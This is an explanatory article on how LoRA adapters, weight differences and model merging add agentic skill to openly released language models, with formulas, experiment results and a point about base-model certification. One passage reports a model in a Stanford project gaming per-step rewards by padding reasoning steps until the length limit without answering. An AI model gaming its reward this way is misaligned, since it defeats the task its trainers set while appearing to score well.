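# How adapters and model merging add agentic skill to released AI models

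## What adapters, weight differences and merges are

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how an AI model behaves when someone loads the two together. Developers use adapters to fit a released model to a new task without retraining all of it. Merging combines existing models by adding, subtracting or averaging their weights, and needs no training. Both techniques began as ways to save storage and computing time, and both can now add agentic skill, which is the ability to pursue a task over many steps by calling tools, reading the results and recovering from errors. Many companies publish the weights of capable models, so the person who adds the skill may have no connection with the company that built the model.

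### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model is a chain of matrix multiplications with simple non-linear steps in between. Text goes in as lists of numbers, each layer multiplies those lists by its matrices, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The entries of the matrices are the model's weights. Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released for download, has about 8 billion weights and takes up about 16 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight.

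Developers set most of the weights in pre-training, which uses enormous amounts of text. Only a few organisations can afford it, as Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026) observe in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*. Fine-tuning continues from those weights with a smaller, narrower set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are examples of the desired output. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks, and an algorithm updates the weights according to a reward.

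Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. It needs a lot of memory because the computer must store, along with each weight, the numbers used to calculate its next adjustment. Li and colleagues give a rule of thumb of 16 GB of graphics memory per billion weights, or 128 GB for a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B. With an adapter, a model with 7 billion weights can be fine-tuned on one consumer graphics card with 24 GB. The released model that the adapter is added to is called the base model.

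### The LoRA formula

Most adapters today use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. They froze each original weight matrix W and trained two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The adapted model then runs with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer picks r, called the rank, before training, and it is usually tiny compared with d and k. For GPT-3, whose matrices are up to 12,288 wide, Hu and colleagues reported that a rank of one or two could suffice. The constant α sets how strongly the adapter acts. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, dividing α by r means that the best learning rate hardly depends on the rank. B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and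 the adapted model begins training identical to the base model.

A small case shows the mechanics. Let W be a 3 × 3 matrix, with rank 1 and α = 2:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&2\\0&3&1\\2&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0&-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying B by A and then doubling the result (since α/r = 2) gives the change, and adding the change to W gives the new matrix:

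$$\frac{\alpha}{r}BA=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\0&0&0\\2&0&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\0&3&1\\4&1&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

Every row of the change is a multiple of the single row in A. This is what rank 1 means, and it lets the adapter alter many entries at once, but only along one pattern. Rank 2 allows two patterns, and rank 3 would allow any change to a matrix of this size. Likewise, LoRA on a real model approaches the freedom of full fine-tuning as the rank rises.

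For the input (1, 1, 0), the original matrix gives (1, 3, 3) and the adapter gives (1, 0, 2), which add up to (2, 3, 5). Multiplying the input by W′ directly gives the same result. A computer can therefore keep A and B separate and add their contribution at every step, or add it to the original matrix once and discard A and B.

### How large the files are

In the toy example, LoRA saves little, since A and B together hold six numbers and W holds nine. At a fixed rank, the saving grows with the size of the matrix. A matrix with m rows and n columns has m × n entries, while its rank-r adapter has (m + n) × r. A square matrix 4,096 on a side has 16.8 million entries, and its rank-1 adapter has 8,192.

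Thinking Machines calculated that a rank-1 adapter covering all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the file takes 6 MB, less than a thousandth of the model's size. A rank-256 adapter has 0.70 billion parameters and takes 1.4 GB, about 9% of the model's size.

Hu and colleagues shrank the file for a fine-tuned GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB by choosing rank 4 and adapting only two of the matrices in each layer. Adapters for agents can be larger. *Efficient On-Device Agents via Adaptive Context Management* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2025) describes a phone assistant built at Samsung Research America on xLAM-2, a model with 3 billion weights. Its rank-64 adapters have about 119 million parameters each, or some 240 MB at 16 bits.

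| Base model | Rank | Adapter parameters | Adapter at 16 bits | Base model at 16 bits | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | about 3 million | 6 MB | 16 GB | Thinking Machines |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 256 | 0.70 billion | 1.4 GB | 16 GB | Thinking Machines |
| xLAM-2 3B | 64 | about 119 million | 240 MB | 6 GB | Vijayvargiya and Lokesh |
| GPT-3 175B | 4 | about 18 million | 35 MB | 350 GB | Hu and colleagues |

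An adapter's file size is a poor guide to what it can learn. Thinking Machines compared two adapters for Llama-3.1-8B with almost the same number of parameters. One was applied only to the attention matrices, which relate the tokens of a text to one another, and the other only to the feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately. The attention-only adapter learned markedly worse. Adapters also do not always use their full rank. Li and colleagues examined rank-32 adapters on a 7-billion-weight Llama model and found an effective rank close to one, using a measure that discounts weak patterns.

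Thinking Machines found that in supervised fine-tuning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. Reinforcement learning appears to need far less capacity.

### Weight differences

An adapter is one way of writing down a change to a model. A more general way is to subtract. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, took the weights of a model after fine-tuning, subtracted the weights it had before, entry by entry, and called the result a task vector. The plainer name is a weight difference:

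$$\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{start}}$$

Here θ stands for all the weights of a model in one long list. In the toy example, the weight difference is the matrix (α/r)BA, so a LoRA adapter is a weight difference in compact form. The weight difference from full fine-tuning has as many entries as the model itself and takes up 16 GB for Llama-3.1-8B.

Adding the difference back to the starting weights restores the fine-tuned model exactly. It is more useful to add it at another strength, or to a different model of the same architecture, by computing θ + λτ with a scaling factor λ. Ilharco and colleagues first tried a negative strength. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic. They then subtracted that weight difference from the original model, which cut its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% and barely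 changed its general ability to predict text.

They also added differences together. They started with eight versions of an image model, each fine-tuned on its own classification task. A model with two of the differences added kept on average 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy, and the best model with all eight kept 91.2%. They then searched the Hugging Face Hub, a public library of models, and found 427 compatible versions of the text model T5 that other people had fine-tuned. Adding differences from this pool to their own text classifiers raised average accuracy from 78.1% to 78.6%. The gain is slight, and they used held-out data to pick the best candidates, but it came from other people's published files without the data used to train them. The results show that adding differences can work for sorting images and labelling short texts, but they leave open whether it can also add agentic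 skill, which involves operating tools over many steps.

### Merging by averaging

Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, define merging as combining the parameters of several networks into one model without additional training. The simplest merge is an average, entry by entry:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta_i$$

The merged model is the same size as any one of its parents and costs the same to run. When two parents started from the same base model θ₀, each equals θ₀ plus its own weight difference, and their average works out as

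$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\tau_1 + \tau_2)$$

Averaging two models halves each parent's changes to the weights, and where the parents changed the same weight in opposite directions, the changes cancel. More complex merging methods exist largely to limit this damage.

The common starting model matters because the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary. For example, suppose two small networks each have inputs x₁ and x₂ and two hidden units. In the first network, unit 1 copies x₁, unit 2 copies x₂, and the output is twice unit 1. In the second, unit 1 copies x₂, unit 2 copies x₁, and the output is twice unit 2. Both networks compute 2x₁. Averaging their weights produces a network in which each hidden unit holds half of x₁ plus half of x₂, and the output is the sum of the two units. The merged network therefore computes x₁ + x₂ instead of 2x₁.

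A layer with n units has n! possible orderings, and networks trained from separate random starting points need not end up with the same one. Fine-tuning from a shared base model keeps the ordering that pre-training established, and it keeps the weights of the models being merged close together. Song and Zheng show that, under standard smoothness assumptions, the amount by which the average of two models is worse than the originals grows at most with the square of the distance between their weights. The models must also share an architecture, or their weights do not match up entry by entry.

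These conditions usually hold, but some methods can join separately trained networks by searching for the matching order of their units before averaging the weights. Song and Zheng concede that nobody fully understands why fine-tuned models with billions of weights merge as well as they do.

### An adapter alone, or folded into a full model

Someone who trains an adapter can publish it without the base model. The usual format comes from PEFT (for "parameter-efficient fine-tuning"), software made by Hugging Face, the company that runs the Hub. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, the weight file contains only the adapter's parameters, so a user also needs the base model to load it. A second small file records settings such as the rank and normally names the base model. The name is recommended, but only the kind of adapter and the layers it attaches to are required. An adapter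 can therefore circulate with no record of its base model, although the shapes of its matrices narrow the possibilities.

Adapter files are easy to share. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* gives the example of a 6.3 MB adapter for a model with 350 million weights. Tinker, the training service of Thinking Machines, exports an adapter as two files without downloading or merging any base weights.

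The alternative is to compute W + (α/r)BA for every adapted matrix and save the result as a merged checkpoint, which takes one command in the PEFT software. The merged checkpoint is a complete model, as large as the base model, and differs from it only in the adapted matrices. It runs without adapter software and slightly faster than the base model with a separate adapter. Hugging Face suggests this form when users cannot get the base model themselves.

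A company that serves many customers will keep adapters separate, because one copy of the base model can then work with all of them. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would take 354 GB as adapters plus one shared base model, compared with 35 TB as full models. An operator who still has A and B can undo a merge by subtracting BA. Someone who downloads only the merged checkpoint cannot do that. To find out what changed, they would have to identify the base model, obtain it and subtract it from the checkpoint.

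### Skill in the weights and skill in the harness

A model only produces text, and changing its weights doesn't alter that. When an agent "calls a tool", the model writes the tool's name and settings in an agreed format. The software around the model, called the harness, reads that text, runs the tool, adds the result to the model's next input and prompts it for the next step. The harness also sets which tools exist, how much of the history the model sees and when the loop stops. The weights determine which tool the model picks, how it fills in the settings, whether it recognises a failed call and what it tries next.

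The Samsung phone assistant combines skills from its base model and its adapter. The base model, xLAM-2, had already been trained in tool use and could chain tools, and the adapter taught it when to hand a request to a larger model in the cloud. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh tested the model with and without the adapter on simulated conversations with tools absent from its training data, and scored it from 0 to 1 on whether it called the tools it needed and no others. The unmodified model scored 0.87 on tasks that required several tools, but only 0.41 on requests it should have handed over. After about four and a half hours of LoRA training on one graphics processor, the score for handing over rose to 1.00, while the score for several tools slipped to 0.83.

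Changes to the harness also affected scores. To save memory, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh had the harness show the model only short descriptions of the tools and load a tool's full definition after the model chose it. This cut the opening text about tools from 3,246 tokens to 347. The score on tasks that mixed phone tools with the cloud dropped from 0.88 to 0.73, but they had also retrained the adapter for the new arrangement, so the harness may not account for all of the drop.

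The absolute scores call for some caution because Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash both generated the training conversations and played the user in these tests. When another model, Qwen3.5-122B, played a less forthcoming user, the fine-tuned assistant scored 0.51 on the tasks with several tools.

### What a certificate on the base model covers

Adapters and merges are a problem for a rule that applies to a model at its release. Suppose an assessor tests an 8-billion-weight model, finds it a poor agent and certifies it. The certificate covers one 16 GB file. Six months later a stranger publishes an adapter of a few hundred megabytes that supplies the missing skill. The certified file still matches the assessed copy exactly, but nobody has assessed the system that people now run. If the stranger publishes a merged checkpoint instead, it won't match the assessed copy, but someone has to think to compare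 them, and the new file may have a new name and be on a different website. Whether the law then treats the stranger as the maker of a new model is a separate question. To anticipate such changes, the assessor could fine-tune the model before certifying it, but would have to guess what data later users will train on, which other models they will merge in and what harness they will use.

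## Reinforcement learning through a small adapter

Reinforcement learning suits agent training because it is often easier to check whether a task succeeded than to write out every correct step. If this kind of training needs only a tiny adapter, the file that turns a poor agent into a good one could be a few megabytes. In 2025, Thinking Machines found that an adapter of rank 1 learned as well as full fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Other researchers have since reproduced the result, and some have found settings in which it fails. There is less evidence from agent tasks, and full fine-tuning still did better in several of those tests.

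### How the training works

An episode is one attempt at a task, from the first token to the last. In most of the experiments below, the model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward does not show which step went wrong.

Most of the experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or something close to it. The model answers the same problem several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The difference is that answer's advantage. If a model gets a problem right in 8 attempts out of 32, the average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The update from one episode is

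$$G = \text{Adv}\cdot\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$$

Here τ is the text the model wrote, p(τ) is the probability the model gave it, and the gradient ∇ is the direction to move the weights θ to make that text more likely. The updates make right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all 32 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the weights don't change.

Training an adapter also takes less computation than full fine-tuning. For an N × N weight matrix, Thinking Machines counted 3N² multiplications per training pass for full fine-tuning and 2N² + 6Nr for an adapter of rank r. At N = 4,096 and rank 1, the adapter needs 33.6 million multiplications, about two thirds of the 50.3 million for full fine-tuning.

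### Rank 1 against full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines trained LoRA adapters at ranks from 1 to 512 on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. In each condition, it tried a range of learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights, and compared the best adapter run with the best full fine-tuning run. Across 14 models, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both may handicap one of them.

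For reinforcement learning, the company started with Llama-3.1-8B and two problem sets, GSM (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). It avoided Qwen models at this stage because their pre-training included data that improves mathematics, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds. On both sets, the rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within noise, and worked over a wider range of learning rates.

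The next runs used Qwen3-8B and DeepMath, a larger set of generally harder problems. At the best learning rate for each setting, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning improved the model almost identically. The trained models also scored similarly on held-out problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Under both methods, the model learned to backtrack and check its own work, and its reasoning grew longer.

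Two conditions limit the result. In reinforcement learning on MATH, an adapter on the attention matrices alone did worse than one on the feed-forward matrices, as it had in supervised training. LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning at large batch sizes, where each update averages over many examples. Thinking Machines saw this in supervised training on 10,000 reasoning examples, where the gap grew with batch size and a higher rank did not close it. The company suspects that LoRA's product of two matrices is harder to optimise than a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so the weakness may matter little in practice.

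Hugging Face used its own training software to reproduce Thinking Machines' rank-1 result on SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. Over 500 updates, the rank-1 adapter, using a learning rate ten times higher, matched the reward curve of full fine-tuning. Hugging Face compared rewards during training, which is weaker evidence than accuracy on new problems. mlsquare's public code repository, *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, contains a second reproduction, which used small datasets and the same tenfold difference in learning rate.

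Related methods give similar results. *SRPO* (2026) describes training in which the model reflects on its failed attempts. A rank-128 adapter trained this way kept 97.8% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on AIME problems, with 1.3% of the trainable parameters. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning on a Llama model with 7 billion weights, using rewards from human feedback instead of a checking program.

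### The information argument

Thinking Machines expected a rank-1 adapter to be enough because reinforcement learning provides little information. Supervised training provides roughly one bit per token because every token has a target, whereas an episode with a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit, however long the text is.

The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers to each, or 320,000 episodes. At no more than one bit per episode, the model had at most 320,000 bits to absorb. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, nearly ten times that number. Earlier research found that a network can store about two bits per parameter, so the adapter would be able to hold about 6 million bits.

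Thinking Machines applied the same count to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning. That run took 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question. This makes 5.3 million episodes and at most 5.3 million bits of information, fewer than the number of parameters in a low-rank adapter. The company predicted that LoRA could replicate the run but did not attempt it.

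The argument also has a formal version. Let R be the unknown reward function, and let S be the gradient term in the update, so that G = S · Adv. Then

$$I(G;R)\;\le\; I\big((S,\text{Adv});R\big)\;=\;I(\text{Adv};R\mid S)\;\le\; H(\text{Adv})$$

where I is the information that one quantity gives about another, H is entropy (the average information in a quantity), and everything is conditional on the training so far. The first step holds because multiplying S by Adv cannot create information. The second holds because S depends only on the model and the text it wrote, and so carries no information about R. The last holds because a quantity cannot give more information than it contains.

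A reward of 0 or 1 has an entropy of one bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.81 bits when it succeeds 25% of the time, and 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time. When success is rare, each reward therefore provides little information for the model to learn from or the adapter to store.

Supervised results are consistent with this. Baseten (2025), an AI infrastructure company, fine-tuned a model to write clinical notes and found that ranks 1 and 4 fell behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while ranks 8 and above did not. Each example had about 1,000 output tokens, so at one bit per token the data held about 30 million bits. If the model was about the size of Llama-3.1-8B, rank 4 would hold about 24 million bits and rank 8 about 48 million. The close agreement is probably partly luck, because one bit per token is only a rough upper limit.

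### What the argument leaves open

By this count, a small adapter has room for what a model can learn from the reward, but training may still fail to find the right weights. Thinking Machines notes that a model that never earns a reward has an advantage of zero in every episode and learns nothing, whatever the adapter's rank.

*Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) shows how large this gap can be. Kazakov and Javat trained three models with about 8 billion weights each on DeepMath-Hard, the 5,399 hardest problems in DeepMath. Qwen3 8B reached 79.3% with its best LoRA adapter. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 2.7% and Apertus 8B 2.3%, although adapters on those models have about the same capacity.

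Kazakov and Javat point out that Qwen3 was pre-trained on about 36 trillion tokens, and Llama and Apertus on about 15 trillion each. They suggest that the best kind of adapter depends on what the model learned in pre-training, but only as a hypothesis, since the three models also differ in architecture, tokenizer and data. A simpler explanation is that Llama and Apertus rarely solved such hard problems and so rarely earned a reward. Llama-3.1-8B did learn from the easier GSM and MATH problems in Thinking Machines' runs.

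A change that takes few bits to choose may still need a high rank to make. Suppose the best change to a weight matrix W were to flip the sign of every entry. One bit is enough to decide whether to do it, but the change itself is −2W, which has the same rank as W, so a rank-1 adapter cannot express it if W has a higher rank. The information argument therefore assumes that LoRA can make the useful changes, and only experiments can confirm that.

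In a Stanford course project, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, Gernitis tried to test the argument directly. If rank 1 is enough to store one bit per episode, a reward that supplies more bits should at some point need a higher rank. Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH with one reward per answer, one per reasoning step, or one per token. A separate scoring model supplied the per-step rewards, and a larger Qwen3 model supplied the per-token rewards. He tested five ranks from 1 to 256 and full fine-tuning, three times each.

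More frequent rewards did not raise the required rank. With one reward per answer, rank 1 scored 55.0% and full fine-tuning 55.3%, up from 37.5% before training. With a reward per token, they scored 42.7% and 42.0% respectively. With a reward per step, accuracy peaked between 46% and 51%, then fell to about zero at every rank and under full fine-tuning. The model had learned to collect reward by adding steps until it reached the length limit without giving an answer.

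These runs were too short to falsify the information argument, although Gernitis concludes that they do. Each run had 100 steps of 16 episodes of at most 1,536 tokens, so even a reward on every token supplied no more than about 2.5 million bits. A rank-1 adapter for a model of this size has roughly a million parameters and holds about 2 million bits. That is nearly as much as the densest reward could supply, so Thinking Machines' argument would also predict little difference between ranks. The scores are noisy too. Gernitis tested on only 100 problems, and rank 4 scored 46.7% with one reward per answer, well below both rank 1 and full fine-tuning.

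His explanation for why rank 1 is enough may be more useful than the test. Before training, the 1.7-billion-weight model solved 30% of MATH problems with one attempt at each and 54% with four. After reinforcement learning with one reward per answer, it solved about 52% with one attempt. Gernitis measured these scores under different conditions, so they are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the adapter let the model do reliably what it could already do some of the time. If agentic skill works the same way, an assessor could get some idea of what a later adapter might bring out by giving the base model several attempts at each task.

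### When larger adapters fail

In supervised training, a higher rank usually brings smaller and smaller gains. Kazakov and Javat found something different with GRPO. They trained Qwen3 8B on DeepMath-Hard at eight ranks with the same recipe:

| Rank | Adapter parameters | Accuracy on DeepMath-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 million | 79.3% |
| 4 | 10.9 million | 79.3% |
| 8 | 22 million | 78.1% |
| 16 | 43.6 million | 76.2% |
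| 32 | 87.2 million | 77.3% |
| 64 | 174 million | 73.1% |
| 128 | 348 million | 4.7% |
| 256 | 696 million | 2.3% |

Kazakov and Javat call the drop after rank 64 "rank collapse". Insufficient capacity cannot explain it, because the adapters that failed were the largest. Training made one pass through the problems with eight answers to each, or about 43,000 episodes, which provided at most 43,000 bits of information. In the failed runs, they found that most of the weight change was concentrated in a few directions, so the extra rank went largely unused.

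Training with a rank-64 adapter worked at a batch size of 64 but collapsed at 128 and 256 in both repeated runs. Training always made one pass through the data, so the larger batches also cut the number of updates from 674 to 337 and 168. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of batch size from that of fewer updates.

Thinking Machines saw no such collapse. It picked the best learning rate for each setting and kept it constant during each run. When Kazakov and Javat tried a constant rate at their batch size of 64, every method collapsed, so they switched to a rate that rises briefly and then decays. They attribute the different results to the combination of batch size, number of updates and learning-rate schedule, and do not claim that rank 128 is a universal limit.

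A possible reason why small adapters are more stable comes from Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*. Reinforcement learning can go wrong when the model drifts too far from where it started, and developers often add a penalty to prevent this. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities and grows as they differ. For a network with one layer, Rottman and colleagues derived the limit

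$$D_{KL}\;\le\;\mu(r)\,e^{\mu(r)}$$

leaving out a small correction term. The quantity μ(r) grows with the rank r, so a low rank keeps the limit on drift tighter. In short training runs on models with 1 to 3 billion weights, measured drift did increase with rank, and LoRA kept its accuracy without the penalty. The proof covers a much simpler network than a language model, and it assumes random starting values for B, which LoRA normally sets to zero.

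In other experiments, small adapters had the opposite problem and learned too little. Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026), in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, used GRPO to train five models of up to 1.5 billion weights, limiting each run to 24 hours on one graphics processor, at a cost of about $7. At rank 8, the models' performance mostly stayed the same. Rank 256 raised the accuracy of DeepScaleR, a small model already trained with reinforcement learning, from 28.9% to 40.0% on AIME 2024. The same rank damaged Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised for mathematics. Khan and colleagues could not compare these results with full fine-tuning, because it did not fit in the processor's memory.

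Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, did make that comparison, with more than 12 kinds of adapter, and also found that rank 1 limited learning. Their main results use rank 32 on reasoning models that DeepSeek had already trained. They report average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems as 40.5% before this training, 42.5% with LoRA and 44.9% with full fine-tuning. A plain average of the six scores in the same table gives 36.6% both before training and with LoRA, and 38.8% with full fine-tuning, so LoRA's gain depends on how the tests are weighted.

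Yin and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method. The tenfold difference in learning rate that Thinking Machines found between LoRA and full fine-tuning suggests that no single rate is likely to suit both. Yin and colleagues' results therefore show how LoRA does at the rate they chose, but not how well it could do at its own best rate.

Changing the design of the adapter may help more than changing its rank. DoRA splits each column of a weight matrix into a length and a direction and applies the low-rank change only to the direction. In the comparison by Yin and colleagues, it scored 46.6%, higher than full fine-tuning. QuanTA builds its change from a chain of small arrays, so a few million parameters can produce a high-rank change. In Kazakov and Javat's runs, it reached 84.0% on DeepMath-Hard, about 5 points above the best LoRA adapter. In an earlier abstract of *Structure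 Over Scale*, on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, Kazakov and Javat claimed that such designs "consistently outperform" LoRA and full fine-tuning. They have since softened this to "competitive" with full fine-tuning.

The collapse at high rank should do little to reassure a regulator who worries about small files, because the adapters that failed would have taken up 700 MB or more. The rank-1 adapter, about 5 MB at 16 bits, tied for the best LoRA score on DeepMath-Hard. The results from Yin and from Khan suggest that training a small adapter with a poor recipe may not help at all, but good recipes are easy to share.

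### Adapters on agent tasks

A mathematics answer is one continuous text, whereas an agent acts, reads the result and acts again, perhaps dozens of times before any reward arrives. A single reward at the end still supplies at most one bit, so the information argument applies unchanged. Agentic tasks may differ, though, in how often the model succeeds by chance and in whether a thin adapter can make the change the model needs.

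The closest match to the original experiments is *RL Learning with LoRA* by kalomaze, who works on prime-rl, an open-source package for reinforcement learning. In the first task, which takes several turns, the model sorts a list of names, the user adds more names, and the model must update the list and mark the new ones. A rank-1 adapter did well on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, but full fine-tuning stayed slightly ahead. The task tests whether a model can keep track of a conversation and involves no tools.

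The same post compares adapters only with each other on two further tasks, putting shuffled sentences back in order and solving mathematics problems. Adapters of ranks 1 and 4 learned more slowly than those of higher rank on both tasks, though kalomaze notes that their scores on the sentence task were still rising when training stopped.

Part of the difference may come from how kalomaze scaled the adapters. He divided α by the square root of the rank, whereas standard LoRA divides it by the rank itself. With α at 64, this multiplies a rank-64 adapter's output by 8 instead of 1, while a rank-1 adapter's output is multiplied by 64 either way. According to Thinking Machines' analysis, the standard scaling already equalises early learning across ranks, so the change would have made the larger adapters learn faster early in training.

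For tasks with real tool use, the most detailed comparison uses supervised training. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Quotient Learning for Low-Rank Adaptation of LLM Agents*, used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which an agent must carry out requests by calling the apps' functions, and programs check the end result. They trained two Qwen3.5 models on recordings of successful attempts. These are the shares of tasks completed on AppWorld's normal and harder test sets:

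| Model and test set | Before training | Plain LoRA | Full fine-tuning | BQ-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, normal | 28.0% | 53.0% | 58.3% | 58.9% |
| 4 billion weights, harder | 12.0% | 35.5% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| 9 billion weights, normal | 36.3% | 60.7% | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| 9 billion weights, harder | 23.0% | 45.1% | 49.6% | 53.0% |

Plain LoRA scored 5 to 9 points below full fine-tuning. The comparison with the untrained model matters more for a rule about certified base models. Plain LoRA nearly doubled the smaller model's score on the normal tasks and nearly tripled it on the harder ones. It also cut the average number of steps on the normal tasks from 31 to 18.

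Zhou and colleagues propose BQ-LoRA, which makes better use of the same rank. Many recorded attempts teach the model almost the same thing, and in ordinary training this repetition crowds out rarer lessons. BQ-LoRA estimates how training on each recording would change the model's decisions at fixed points in the recorded tasks, and gives less weight to recordings whose effects overlap. It then compresses the combined update back to the adapter's rank while disturbing those decisions as little as possible. The resulting single adapter beat full fine-tuning in three of the four rows, which suggests that plain LoRA's shortfall comes at least partly from how it uses its capacity.

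LoRA has done worse on web browsing, where *TimeWarp* (2026) found that it fell significantly behind full fine-tuning at several ranks. The agents with adapters took fewer steps, but partly because they tended to stop early with the wrong answer. Shorter runs were a sign of skill on AppWorld, so step counts mean little without success rates.

Two other comparisons favour adapters. *Efficient Multimodal Planning Agent for Visual Question-Answering* (2026) found that LoRA and full fine-tuning performed comparably in training an agent to plan how to answer questions about images, but only the LoRA model could still answer ordinary questions about images properly. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) found in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* that LoRA outperformed full fine-tuning, and concluded that it better preserves a model's existing agentic behaviour.

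Laskar and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion weights. Supervised LoRA was the best method in 15 of 18 settings when the test data resembled the training data. When the test data came from a different dataset, GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, won in 29 of 54 settings, but its average lead over supervised training was under one point. Someone adding tool use to a released model may therefore not need reinforcement learning if they have good examples for the model to copy.

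*ToolBrain* (2025) presents a framework for training tool-using agents with reinforcement learning. Its main example is an email-search agent. It uses LoRA because episodes with many actions produce long texts that take up a lot of memory. This is evidence that adapters are practical for such work and that developers choose them, but it does not show how much skill the agents lose as a result.

Agents pose a further difficulty because learning to reason and learning to call tools can interfere with each other. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) reports an experiment that measured separately what reasoning tokens and tool-call tokens contributed to learning. Training on both together pulled the weights in conflicting directions. A single low-rank adapter can change the weights in only a few directions, which both kinds of token must share. Zhou and colleagues tested a method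 that gives reasoning and tool use their own low-rank modules, and it beat plain LoRA on the normal AppWorld tasks by 3.6 points with the smaller model and 6.0 points with the larger one.

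## An agent that switches adapters in the middle of a task

Developers can keep skills from interfering with each other by training a separate adapter for each and loading one at a time. Ge (2026), in *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)*, kept two skills in separate adapters and gave the model a tool for switching between them while it worked. The model passed 116 of 200 tasks this way, compared with 64 with no adapter. With a single adapter trained on both skills, it passed none.

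### Two invented notations

Ge, an independent researcher, used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly released model with 35 billion weights that could already use tools. To make sure the skills were new to the model, Ge invented two notations. Fauxjson is JSON, a common format for storing data, with its symbols swapped, so that a colon might become an opening brace. Fauxthon is the programming language Python with its keywords and symbols swapped. Ge trained one rank-16 adapter on 20,000 translations into Fauxjson and another on 20,000 Fauxthon exercises.

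In each task, the agent translates YAML data into JSON or Fauxjson, then writes a program in Python or Fauxthon that sorts, counts or otherwise processes the data. To pass, the agent must translate the file correctly, and its program must give correct results on ten inputs, nine of which the agent never sees. Ge set 50 tasks for each of the four combinations of data format and programming language. Tasks in ordinary JSON and Python serve as a control, because they need neither adapter.

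The switching tool offers three settings: the Fauxjson adapter, the Fauxthon adapter, or the base model alone. A 103-token worked example showed the model how to use it. Ge compared this with several alternatives. In one, the harness always loaded the adapter that matched the type of file the agent was writing. In another, the main model wrote a prompt for a subagent, a separate run of the model that could use a specialist adapter. Anthropic's commercial model Claude Sonnet 5, with no adapter, served as a reference. The numbers below are passes out of 50 for each combination.

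| Setting | JSON and Python | Fauxjson and Python | JSON and Fauxthon | Fauxjson and Fauxthon | Total of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 64 |
| Fauxjson adapter throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fauxthon adapter throughout | 19 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 30 |
| One adapter trained on both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subagents | 38 | 2 | 19 | 0 | 59 |
| Switching by file type | 45 | 18 | 30 | 8 | 101 |
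| Self-switching | 45 | 37 | 30 | 4 | 116 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49 | 8 | 16 | 2 | 75 |

Self-switching passed 52 more tasks than the base model, and 37 of those came from the combination of Fauxjson and Python. In that combination, the agent added one new skill to several it already had, and the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

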